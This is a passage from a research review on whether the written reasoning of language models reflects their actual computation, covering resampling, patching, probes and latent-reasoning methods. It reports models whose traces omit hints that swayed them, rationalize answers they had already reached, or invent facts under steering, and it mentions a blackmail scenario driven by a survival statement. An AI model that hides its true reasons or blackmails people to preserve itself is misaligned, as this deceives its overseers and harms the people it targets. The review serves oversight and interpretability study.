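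The continuation depends only on the text, so the difference must come from the words and not from who wrote them. A resampled sentence fits what comes before it, but it is also often more specific than a handwritten one. After a thought about getting hold of Kyle's passcode, one resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", while a handwritten one was "Actually, I'm not sure about this". The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of how well a sentence fits from the effect of what it adds.

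Negative results from handwritten edits are harder to interpret than positive ones. An edit that changes the answer shows that the text at that point matters, but if the answer stays the same, the model may still depend heavily on its trace and have ignored the handwritten sentence because it didn't belong there. This problem is serious for studies of decisions but less so for the tests with altered arithmetic, since models do seem to respond to outside text in mathematics.

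### A hint that acts through the trace

Traces often leave out a hint that changed the answer. To find out how such hints work, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong option. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the model choosing that option by more than 10 percentage points, and for each chose a trace that ended at the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

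They then cut each trace off after every sentence, placed each fragment under the same question without the hint, and let the model continue it 100 times. The medical experiment with 40 silent traces has the same design. The longer the fragment, the more often the model chose the hinted option, and the increase was usually gradual. No single sentence accounted for most of the increase, and the reasoning was never odd enough to make the model backtrack immediately when the hint was missing.

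Some of this rise would occur without any hint, because keeping more of a trace that ends at B generally makes B more likely, whatever led the model there. A useful control would be traces that reached the same wrong option by chance, with no hint in the question.

Transplanting shows that these 40 traces lead the model to the hinted option even without the hint. For an indirect effect, the hint must also make such traces more common. Macar and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Across all their traces, "Wait", which often begins a reconsideration, appeared 30 percent less often when the question contained a hint. An unmentioned cause can evidently act through the trace by affecting which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders.

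They call this "nudged reasoning" and contrast it with the model settling on the hinted answer and then inventing a justification. If they are right, someone looking for a lie in the trace may not find one, because each step is only slightly biased.

#### Names on a résumé

The same approach can reveal a bias that no experimenter planted. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level computing job. They kept the résumés the same but changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They then grouped similar sentences from thousands of traces and measured how much the chance of an interview changed when each kind of sentence appeared.

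A sentence's effect on the decision can be very different from its correlation with the decision. Traces that contain "Therefore, the answer is no" end in a rejection 99 percent of the time, but writing that sentence has almost no effect because the earlier text has already determined the decision. The remark that the question is only whether to interview the candidate, however, raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses the same kind of measure, known in reinforcement learning as the advantage of a step.

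Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often for Black women than for White men, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.25). In a separate regression, the presence or absence of certain kinds of sentence accounted, on average, for 77.5 percent of the names' effect. That figure doesn't come from resampling, so it is weaker evidence of causation.

### Attribution without new text

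Resampling takes a lot of computation, since drawing 100 continuations from each sentence of a 100-sentence trace means generating 10,000 new pieces of text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that takes less computation and generates no text. It removes one sentence, runs the rest of the original trace through the network, and records how much less probable each later sentence becomes. With one run per sentence, it can estimate the influence of every sentence on every later one, so a trace of 100 sentences takes a little over 100 runs.

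Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four small reasoning models and five question sets. They removed the sentences it ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the later text fell. AttriCoT's ranking caused a larger fall than rival rankings in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The test somewhat favours AttriCoT because it measures almost the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates.

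This saving limits AttriCoT to measuring how probable the existing words would be without a sentence. It doesn't show what the model would write instead. Deleting a survival statement from a blackmail trace might make the exact wording of the next sentence less likely, even if the model would still blackmail Kyle just as often. Removing one sentence at a time can also miss the effect of an idea that the trace states twice, because the other copy remains.

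### Where the answer becomes fixed

In the transplant experiment, the model kept reasoning after each cut. Many studies instead stop the model and make it answer immediately. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) distinguishes the commitment, which is the probability that the model would be right if it had to answer now, from the verdict, which is the probability that it will be right if it continues. Two traces can both have a verdict of 50 percent while their commitments are 75 and 25 percent. Stopping would then make a right answer more likely for the first trace and less likely for the second.

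Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, force an answer after every sentence and record the model's confidence in it. They call the sentence with the largest jump in confidence the commitment boundary. If the confidence after each of five sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the fourth sentence.

Such boundaries appeared in three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. It came 43 to 68 percent of the way through the trace, depending on the questions. In Gemma 4, it came after only 13 to 23 percent. The rest of the trace often included hedging and rechecking, but the model's confidence stayed high.

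A forced answer has to come almost immediately, so confidence may jump because the remaining work has become small enough to do without writing, rather than because the model has just had a crucial insight. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found something similar when models could continue for a limited number of tokens. Success often jumped at some point in the trace, but usually because the rest of the solution now fitted the limit. Only one of 178 cases showed a large advantage from the existing text that fresh attempts couldn't match, though continuing the trace usually took fewer tokens than starting again.

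Where the boundary falls also depends on how it is defined. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only once every later forced answer is correct. On arithmetic problems, this happened near the end of the trace.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a small classifier could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its hidden states almost from the start on questions that mostly require recall. On harder, graduate-level science questions, the predictions improved gradually as the trace went on. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty, but they had dropped every question the model could answer correctly without a trace, which would remove many of the easiest ones.

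#### Cutting the rest of the trace

Once the answer no longer changes, the model could stop writing. Scalena and colleagues trained a classifier to detect this point from the hidden states and ended the trace there. This cut traces by up to 55 percent, but accuracy suffered more than their abstract suggests. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first signal saved 39 percent of the tokens but kept only 89 percent of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26 percent of the tokens and kept 98 percent of the accuracy. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6 percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97 to 86 percent.

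They also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on the 2025 AIME and again forced an answer. The model gave its original answer 95 percent of the time when they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, and 61 percent when they changed a fifth before it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 72 and 27 percent.

The comparison is uneven because changing the later numbers left the correct early reasoning in view, while changing the early numbers also meant removing everything after the boundary, including any passage that might have corrected the errors. And if changing half of the later numbers alters more than a quarter of the answers, the answers still depend on that text.

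### Decorative steps

A step can matter even if removing it doesn't change the answer. Suppose a trace works out that 47 × 36 = 1692 and then checks this as 36 × 50 − 36 × 3 = 1692. Either calculation is enough to get the answer. If an experimenter corrupts the check, the model can still use the first calculation, so a test that changes one step at a time would classify the check as decorative.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, therefore test each step twice. They slightly change the numbers in the step and see how much the probability of the model's original answer changes, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too:

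score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

In the example, spoiling the check might lower the probability of 1692 from 0.98 to 0.97 when the first calculation is intact, and from 0.70 to 0.10 when it isn't. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.01 + 0.60) = 0.305, so the check counts as something the model uses.

In a post about an earlier version of the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues wrote that most steps are decorative. The current version's results are more mixed. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super. The steps that matter were scattered among the others throughout the traces.

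Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps left Nemotron3-Super's accuracy mostly intact, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. When Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened traces, its average output on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488 with no loss of accuracy, a reduction of one third, although the paper reports it as 66 percent.

These scores probably undercount useful steps, because Zhao and colleagues force an answer immediately after each step they test. Early in a long solution, the forced answer may be wrong with or without the step. A line such as "let's try substitution" would then score close to zero, even if the whole solution follows from it. This may be one reason why later steps scored higher on average. The planning sentences in the blackmail traces had their effect through the text that followed, which this test cuts off.

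### Are the later steps checks?

Rechecking can be useful even if it rarely changes the answer. Suppose a model reaches a wrong answer in five traces out of 100, and checking corrects three of them. Accuracy rises from 95 to 98 percent, but removing the check would leave the answer unchanged in the other 97 traces, where it would appear decorative.

Zhou and colleagues took 90 points at which a small DeepSeek reasoning model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem. At each point they inserted a sentence that announced an error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right 32.2 percent of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6 percent of the time, close to the 94.4 percent it reached without the insertion.

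The inserted sentence was abrupt, and the model could still reread the correct working, so a subtle mistake of the model's own might be harder to repair. Later text also improved answers when nothing had been inserted. Among traces still running after 2,048 tokens, the accuracy of forced answers rose over the next 2,048 tokens by 8.5 percentage points for the small model and 20 for a larger one. Continuing occasionally did harm. From 379 positions where the small model had the right answer, continuing lowered its accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

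Some self-checks seem to have little or no effect on the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues found cases in which the earlier steps contained altered numbers and the check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer. In the earlier version of their work, 12 percent of one model's self-checking steps and 21 percent of another's had scores near zero. They then shifted the hidden states of unused checks in a direction typical of steps that the model uses. At best, this led the model to the right answer in about 51 percent of the cases where it had not used a correct check, so the information was available to it.

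However, Zhao and colleagues forced the model to answer right after the check. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the forced answers were also mostly wrong, and the model recovered only when it could keep writing. Some of the checks that seemed to have no effect might have worked if the model had been allowed to continue.

Boppana and colleagues provide indirect evidence that rechecking often reflects real uncertainty. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to recall questions, reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realizations were about half as common per step when the hidden states indicated high confidence throughout. In one trace, the model dropped an answer based on Python 2 because the question was about Python 3, and the prediction from its hidden states changed at about the same time as the text. Across many traces, though, neither the hidden states nor the text consistently changed first.

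## Three-digit addition: comparing the written steps with the internal ones

Resampling shows which sentences influence an answer, but not how the network gets from one written step to the next. Addition suits that question because every step has a definite result. In the Brown University study *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. The model may be able to add them without writing anything, so it isn't obvious whether it uses its written steps.

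### One sum, step by step

Asked for 111 + 435, the model splits the second number into 400, 30 and 5 and adds one part at a time:

1. 111 + 400 = 511
2. 511 + 30 = 541
3. 541 + 5 = 546
4. It states that the sum is 546.
5. It repeats that it should output only 546.

It then gives the answer, 546. The wording varies between runs, so Kang and colleagues wrote 256 traces in one fixed format based on the model's own, each with different numbers. They changed a number that a step depends on and recorded what the model wrote next. In step 2, for example, they might change 511 to 611. If the model adds the numbers written in the trace, it will write 641, the counterfactual output. If it writes 541, the change had no effect.

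Averaged over the five steps, the model produced the counterfactual output 39.3 percent of the time. In step 4, it only has to copy the sum from step 3, but it copied an altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. Kang and colleagues conclude that when the model gave the original sum, it had already determined its answer independently of the trace. That doesn't quite follow, because "541 + 5" still appears just before the altered sum, and the model could have added the two numbers again.

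Changing more than one number at once is more informative. The number 511 appears twice in the trace, as the result of step 1 and at the start of step 2. The table shows how often the model wrote 641, or its equivalent in the other sums.

| Number changed to 611 | Counterfactual output (percent) |
|---|---|
| Only the 511 that ends step 1 | 9.4 |
| Only the 511 that starts step 2 | 21.1 |
| Both | 100 |

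The first two rates add up to about 30 percent. They would add up to 100 if the model always relied on one copy or the other, so when the copies differ, the model usually gets 541 with the help of something else, probably the numbers in the question. When both copies are 611, the model always writes 641, even though the question and "111 + 400" are still in its context. Likewise, changing only the last mention of the sum never altered the final answer, but changing the last two altered it 99.2 percent of the time.

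The model therefore seems to follow the written numbers as long as they agree with each other, which they nearly always do in an undisturbed trace.

### What the model does with an error

In a second experiment, the model could keep writing after the change. Kang and colleagues read 60 of the 3,072 continuations and had a Claude model sort all of them into four groups, shown here in percent.

| What the model did | By hand | By Claude |
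|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3 | 66.6 |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Added an odd step that led back to the right answer | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Reached a wrong sum, then stated the right one | 13.3 | 6.0 |

The hand-labelled cases come from only five different sums, so those percentages are rough.

The last two groups look like rationalization. In one case, the experimenters made the model begin 252 + 175 by adding 500. It then subtracted 325 and got the right answer, 427. Subtracting 325 makes sense only if the model had already computed the sum, at least roughly. In another case, the written steps for 148 + 753 led to 601, but the model then gave the correct sum, 901.

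Explicit correction is harder to interpret. A model that writes "Wait" after "111 + 400 = 611" may have checked the addition and found it wrong, which would mean it is relying on its written steps. It may instead have already computed the final answer, 546, internally and found 611 inconsistent with that answer. The text would look the same in both cases. Even if the new trace is sound reasoning, it differs from the one the model would have written without the error.

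### Changing the number inside the network

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model was detecting the altered numbers and working around them. To test this on step 2, they left 511 in the text and used activation patching, one layer at a time. The replacement hidden state came from a different sum, such as 111 + 535, in which 611 is the correct number at that point.

Patching in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the counterfactual output, while patching in earlier or later layers mostly left the original output unchanged. Late patches probably fail because the network has already determined the next number. The proposed explanation for why early patches fail is that the network compares each number with its context and marks any mismatch in that number's hidden state. A patch in a middle layer would come after this check, so it would change the number without the change being marked as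 a mismatch.

They then looked at attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones. If the model discounts an altered number, it should attend to it less. They recorded the attention patterns from 20 unaltered sums and made the model use them while processing the altered ones. As a control, they did the same with patterns from 20 altered sums.

| Attention pattern | Counterfactual output (percent) |
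|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1 |
| Fixed, from undisturbed sums | 73.3 |
| Fixed, from altered sums | 14.7 |

(The rate of explicit correction was also 73.3, by coincidence.) The control matters because forcing any outside pattern on a network could disrupt it. Only the undisturbed patterns raised the rate, so the shift in attention seems to be a large part of how the model avoids the altered number.

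The result is clearest for step 2. In step 4, both kinds of fixed pattern lowered the rate, perhaps because the model can reach the original answer there by many routes and borrowed attention damages some of them. It is also unclear what the mark is. Subtracting a direction associated with backtracking from the hidden states raised the rate in step 2 from 21.1 to 56.6 percent, but the average difference between altered and unaltered states hardly resembled that direction.

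### When a test changes the mechanism

Suppose a model uses its written number in every unedited sum, but when somebody alters that number, the model detects the mismatch 79 percent of the time and works out the result from the question instead. An editing test would then find that the written step matters only 21 percent of the time, even though the model uses it every time when nobody edits it.

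Something like this probably happens in step 2. It could also affect many of the text-editing experiments on other tasks. When an answer survives an edit, the model may have stopped using the step only because the edit made it look wrong. The reverse error can also occur. Kang and colleagues cite work in which changing a hidden state activated a pathway the network doesn't normally use, making an unimportant state look important.

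Fixing attention is itself an intervention that takes away the model's ability to check, so the 73.3 percent is not the true degree of reliance either. But it does show that the 21.1 percent can't be read as a direct measure of reliance.

### How Claude adds without writing

The written line "511 + 30 = 541" does not show how the network adds 511 and 30. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered 36 + 59 without written steps. Two paths ran in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

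Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself. Other models have their own methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating these points, much as you would add hours on a clock.

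Claude's account of carrying the 1 is false, but it isn't a chain of thought in the sense used so far, because Claude gave it after the answer and it couldn't have influenced the answer. The traces in the addition study come before the answer and describe intermediate results, not the method for each small addition. A trace can correctly list 511 and 541 as intermediate results even if the network gets from one to the other by an approximate path and a last-digit path.

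The same research found some written steps that matched the model's internal computation and some that apparently did not. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal features included the step its text described, taking the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Their method captures only part of the network's computation, though, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words also took them a few hours, which makes long traces impractical to study this way.

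### Sub-answers that appear as the trace is written

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) judge traces more favourably in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. Their problems are short sets of equations with single-digit values. In one, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model has to find A. In the trace, the model first works out B = 5, then substitutes it to get A = 6.

They trained simple classifiers called linear probes to read the values of A and B from the hidden states at each token and layer. Before the trace began, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B got A right only 18 percent of the time and B 50 percent. Once the model was writing, probes could read both almost perfectly, usually a few tokens before the values appeared in the text. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. The probes could never reliably read the value of a variable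 that the answer didn't need.

A linear probe can miss a value that is present, since the network might encode it in a form the probe can't read. Kudo and colleagues therefore also patched hidden states from one problem into another. Patching the later part of the trace changed the final answer, while patching the question had little effect. Each step depended mostly on the most recent equation that contained the value it needed. They conclude that the trace faithfully reflects how the model computes its answer.

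#### Why the studies disagree

The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Kudo's models started writing with no readable value of A to fall back on. GPT-OSS-20B can probably estimate a three-digit sum from the question, which gives it another way to reach the answer when a written number looks wrong.

The two studies also intervened differently. Kudo and colleagues patched the question and left the text of the trace intact, so the trace remained internally consistent. In the addition study, single edits made the trace inconsistent, but when both copies of a number were changed, GPT-OSS-20B followed the trace every time. In both studies, the model followed a trace whose relevant numbers were consistent, even when the trace conflicted with the question.

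The choice of model may also matter. GPT-OSS-20B was trained to write long traces and often corrects itself, while Kudo's models copied a fixed format from three examples that contained no corrections. In the addition study, a small DeepSeek reasoning model followed altered numbers much more often than GPT-OSS-20B did. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the DeepSeek model's heavy training on mathematics, but its traces also had a different format, which may explain part of the difference.

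Kudo and colleagues also limited their question to whether the answer depends on the trace. They did not ask whether the model's state before the trace determines what the trace will contain.

### An index of reliance on the trace

Two arithmetic tasks can't show how common either pattern is. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, propose a measure that works on any task, the CoT Mediation Index. They take a run with a trace and, at one layer, replace the hidden states of the trace's tokens with states from a run without a trace. The drop in the log-probability of the reference answer is d_trace. They then do the same to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the trace, which gives d_control. The index is

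(d_trace − d_control) / (d_trace + d_control)

with negative values, and cases where both drops are tiny, set to zero. If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the random tokens matter as much as the trace, it is 0.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, the index averaged over all layers was 0.082 for the small Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but lacks the same training in reasoning. It was zero for Qwen3-4B. On questions about common misconceptions, the index was near zero almost throughout. On grade-school word problems, it tended to be higher when the problem took more calculation.

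A model can use its trace and still get a low score. By layer 20, for example, the states of later tokens may already contain the information they need from the trace, so changing the trace's states there would have no effect. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this. Averaging over all layers adds to this problem, because a trace that matters a great deal at three of 36 layers gets a score close to zero.

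The score for Qwen3-4B shows that the index is a poor guide to a model in general. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup task, patching a single layer of the same model changed its answer to the predicted one in about 77 percent of cases. The published figures may also be unreliable, because each profile rests on 20 questions and the entries for two unrelated models are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

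### Moving part of a trace into a direct answer

If a trace's hidden states contain the solution, copying them into a run without a trace should help the model solve the problem. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested this on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied the hidden state of one trace token over that of the last token in a prompt that asked only for the answer, then let the model continue.

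Without a patch, 8.7 percent of Llama's direct answers were right, and 19.8 percent of Qwen's. With patches, at least one attempt gave the right answer for 99.5 percent of the problems with Llama and 99.7 percent with Qwen, including nearly all the problems for which the original trace gave the wrong answer.

Those figures are less remarkable than they sound, because each problem got a patch from every token of its trace at about half of the layers, which gives well over a thousand attempts for a 100-token trace. In Llama, a single patch succeeded only 18 to 33 percent of the time, depending on the layer. As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same size, and 20.7 percent of these replacements still worked.

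It is also doubtful that the patched state contained the solution. Patches from the first quarter of the trace worked best, although little of the problem has been solved by then. Many successful patches made the model write out its reasoning despite the instruction to give only the answer. In Llama, patches gave the right answer 62.5 percent of the time when they led to a full written solution and 10.8 percent of the time when they led to a bare answer. A patch may often work by switching the model back to reasoning step by step. If so, the experiment is evidence that writing out the steps helps.

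Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, made a similar transfer using individual features, directions in the hidden states that tend to have one recognisable meaning. Transferring features from a step-by-step prompt raised the probability of the right answer in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. They took the features at the end of a prompt containing worked examples, before the model had written anything, so the effect comes from the prompt rather than from a trace.

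### Answers decided in advance

On some questions, probes can often predict a model's answer before it writes the first word of the trace. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They measured how often a probe ranked a case that ends in yes above one that ends in no, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.99 or higher for questions about anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, and 0.81 to 0.96 for the plausibility of sentences about sport. They were lower for logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, which was also the task where traces helped most. Kudo's equations resemble that task more than the others.

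Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states while the models wrote. This flipped many answers, and did so more often than adding an unrelated direction of the same size. Some of the resulting traces contained invented facts. In one, a model wrote that Lionel Messi plays basketball and used that to reach the steered answer. In others, the stated facts were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

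The direction comes from the state before the trace, but the experimenters added it at every token afterwards. The result therefore shows that the direction influences the answer, but not that the early state alone would have fixed it. Other results in the same paper suggest that an early answer isn't final. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20 percent of the answers in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, so the models could usually answer without their reasoning. But on anachronisms, a misleading trace overturned more than half of the answers in every model.

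*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two small reasoning models deciding whether to call a software tool. Probes predicted the decision before the first word of the trace, with scores above 0.9 on the same scale. At the strongest setting, steering reversed 11 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A steering direction from an unrelated task reversed none.

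In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool controlled the volume. Without steering, the model said it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it wrote that the request was about playing music, not the volume, but then treated the volume tool as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100.

The trace seems to affect the decision even here. On one benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call worked 62 percent of the time when the model wrote a trace and 29 percent when it didn't. If the decision were complete before the trace, writing the trace should make little difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because a longer output also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

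### Is reasoning mainly internal?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, uses evidence of this sort to argue that researchers should by default treat reasoning as happening in the hidden states rather than the written trace. The paper compares three explanations for why traces help: the reasoning happens mainly in the text, it happens mainly in the hidden states, or a longer output simply gives the model more computation.

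Wang also reports experiments comparing the three with equal compute. Methods that act on hidden states led by 1.9 points on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, while methods that act on the text led by 2.3 points on a task that required a written search plan. Extra sampling and search led by 3.4 points on harder mathematics. No method was clearly best at writing code. Wang therefore presents the thesis as a default for ordinary tasks rather than a universal law.

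The way tasks are classified partly explains this result. A task is "ordinary" if nothing forces the answer to depend on the text, and the answer follows the text when the experiment makes a written plan part of the task. Tasks that have no such requirement but are too long to finish in one pass are more interesting. Kudo's equations are a small example, and the answer depended heavily on the trace.

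The thesis is also hard to falsify. Hidden states are computed from the tokens and each new token is computed from the hidden states, so patching the states at a trace's tokens gives evidence about both. The thesis is plainly true if it means only that the model does the computing and the text does not. The claim worth testing is that the decisive information passes from one step to the next without going through the written tokens. The number of layers limits how much serial work can be done that way, except in models designed to reason without text.

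The evidence for this narrower claim varies by task. The thesis fits small models fairly well on easy yes-or-no questions, where they often seem to have an answer before they write anything. It also fits the way networks carry out a single addition, but it fits the sequence of additions less well, since GPT-OSS-20B followed the written numbers whenever both copies agreed. Wang accepts that the thesis would weaken if edits to the text repeatedly had more effect than matched changes to hidden states. Text edits did have more effect than patches in the lookup task, but the two changes weren't closely matched.

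Wang's thesis holds up less well than Wang's advice to vary the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation separately, with a control for each. The GSM8K patching experiment changed all three at once whenever a patched state led the model to write a new solution.

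## Reasoning in hidden vectors: Coconut, CODI and GPT-6 Astra

A standard transformer can carry out no more dependent steps than it has layers unless it writes intermediate steps as text. Some experimental models avoid this limit by passing hidden vectors from one step to the next, so they can work through many dependent steps without writing anything. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the best known of these methods, Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought".

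### Coconut: a hidden state in place of a word

Once an ordinary language model has sampled a token, it looks up that token's embedding, a vector that stands for the token, and uses it as the next input. Coconut skips the sampling and the lookup:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that starts the hidden reasoning.
2. The topmost hidden state at the marker becomes the next input, in the place where a token's embedding would normally go.
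3. The network runs on this input and produces a new topmost state, which becomes the input after that.
4. After a fixed number of hidden steps, a second marker returns the model to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a written token carries at most about 16 bits of information, while even the smallest version's hidden state has 768 numbers. That version has 12 layers, so with six hidden steps a calculation can pass through 7 × 12 = 84 layers before the answer begins.

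Nobody knows in advance what the vectors should contain, so Hao and colleagues start from written traces and remove them in stages. Suppose the trace for 47 × 36 has the lines "47 × 30 = 1410", "47 × 6 = 282" and "1410 + 282 = 1692". The model first learns to write all three. Then two hidden steps replace the first line, and the model learns to predict the other two lines and the answer. Four hidden steps then replace the first two lines, and finally six replace the whole trace. The vectors only have to make the remaining text easier to predict, so they don't have to reproduce the deleted text.

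The table shows accuracy in percent on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues made.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written trace | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| No trace | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Same stages, with a meaningless "pause" token for each hidden step | 24.1 | 96.6 |
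| Same stages, with nothing in place of the deleted text | 21.6 | 95.5 |

On GSM8K, hidden steps scored 10 points higher than pause tokens, so the vectors' content seems to matter, not only the extra computation. But Coconut needs written traces for training. When it trained only on questions and answers, without the stages, it did no better than a model with no trace. TRICE could learn from answers alone, probably because its model could already write some sound traces, whereas GPT-2 had never taken its own hidden states as input.

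In ProsQA, the model reads statements such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus" and must find a path through them from a character to a category. Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut does well because a vector can represent several paths at once, while a written trace has to follow one. In one puzzle, they made the model switch to text after a single hidden step, and the most probable next category was "lempus", at 0.33. When it switched after two hidden steps, the most probable was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 0.87.

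The results in the table fit this explanation poorly. A model that went through the same training stages but had no hidden steps scored 95.5 percent on ProsQA, so most of the improvement came from the training schedule. The probabilities don't establish a parallel search either, since any language model gives some probability to several next words before the sampler picks one.

### CODI: matching the state before the answer

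*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on two tasks at once. As a teacher, the model learns to write a trace and then the answer. As a student, it learns to take six hidden steps before answering. A penalty pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:".

penalty = (1/M) Σ_l |h_teacher(l) − h_student(l)|

Here l runs over the model's M layers, and the penalty's gradient passes only through the student's states. The idea is that the teacher's states at the colon summarise the written trace, so a student that reaches the same states should give the same answer. No hidden step has to match a written step, so the student can reach the final states by any route.

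Shen and colleagues delete the last step of each written trace before training. Otherwise the teacher could copy the result from that step, and its states at the colon would contain little else. When they kept the last step, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7 to 31.7 percent. Without the penalty, it fell to 24.5 percent.

CODI's 43.7 percent nearly equals the 44.1 percent that GPT-2 scored with written traces, and CODI was 2.7 times as fast. The gap was wider for a Llama model with a billion parameters, which scored 55.6 percent with hidden steps and 61.6 percent with written ones. The written traces averaged only about 25 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about problems for which a reasoning model writes thousands.

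To see what the vectors contain, Shen and colleagues decoded each one into the tokens the model would be most likely to write from it. In one problem this gave 20, 7 and 27, the correct intermediate results, with apparently meaningless vectors in between. The decoded results matched the reference solution 97.1 percent of the time for problems with one intermediate result, 83.9 percent for two and 75.0 percent for three. This test is generous because it included only problems the model answered correctly and counted a number if it was among the top five tokens.

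The vectors probably contain more than these numbers. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write only the intermediate results, it scored 34.0 percent.

### ReGuLaR: random hidden steps

Coconut and CODI always produce the same vectors for the same question, so there is no distribution over traces to average, and sampling 40 times and voting would add nothing. Their hidden steps are better described as further layers of computation than as latent variables in the statistical sense.

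*ReGuLaR*, from January 2026, makes the hidden steps random. At step k the model computes a mean μ_k and a spread σ_k from the question and the earlier hidden steps, then draws

z_k = μ_k + σ_k ε

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution.

Training again needs written traces. The method cuts each trace into K segments and renders each segment as an image. An image encoder, built to compress pages of text, turns the image into a vector, and a small trainable network converts this into a distribution for the corresponding hidden step. Training then maximises the average of

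log p(y|x,z) + Σ_k log p(segment k|z_k) − Σ_k KL(p(z_k|x, earlier steps) ‖ p(z_k|segment k))

The first term is high when the hidden steps lead to the right answer, and the second is high when each step's vector predicts the words of its segment. The last term is the same kind of penalty as in Variational Reasoning. It pulls the distribution the model can compute from the question towards one based on the written reasoning.

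*ReGuLaR* uses the term "posterior" differently from Variational Reasoning, where the posterior was the distribution that had access to the answer. *ReGuLaR* calls the distribution based on the question the "posterior" and the one based on the written reasoning the "prior". Its model never conditions its hidden steps on the answer, so it can't rationalize as an answer-guided proposer can, though it can still learn from rationalizations in the written traces.

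The objective also isn't quite a lower bound on the probability of the written trace. In the original derivation, the prior for a hidden step depends only on the words before the predicted word. The method instead uses a prior that depends on the whole segment, including the predicted word, because recomputing the prior for every word would be slow. This may work well in practice, but the inequality no longer applies to the original likelihood.

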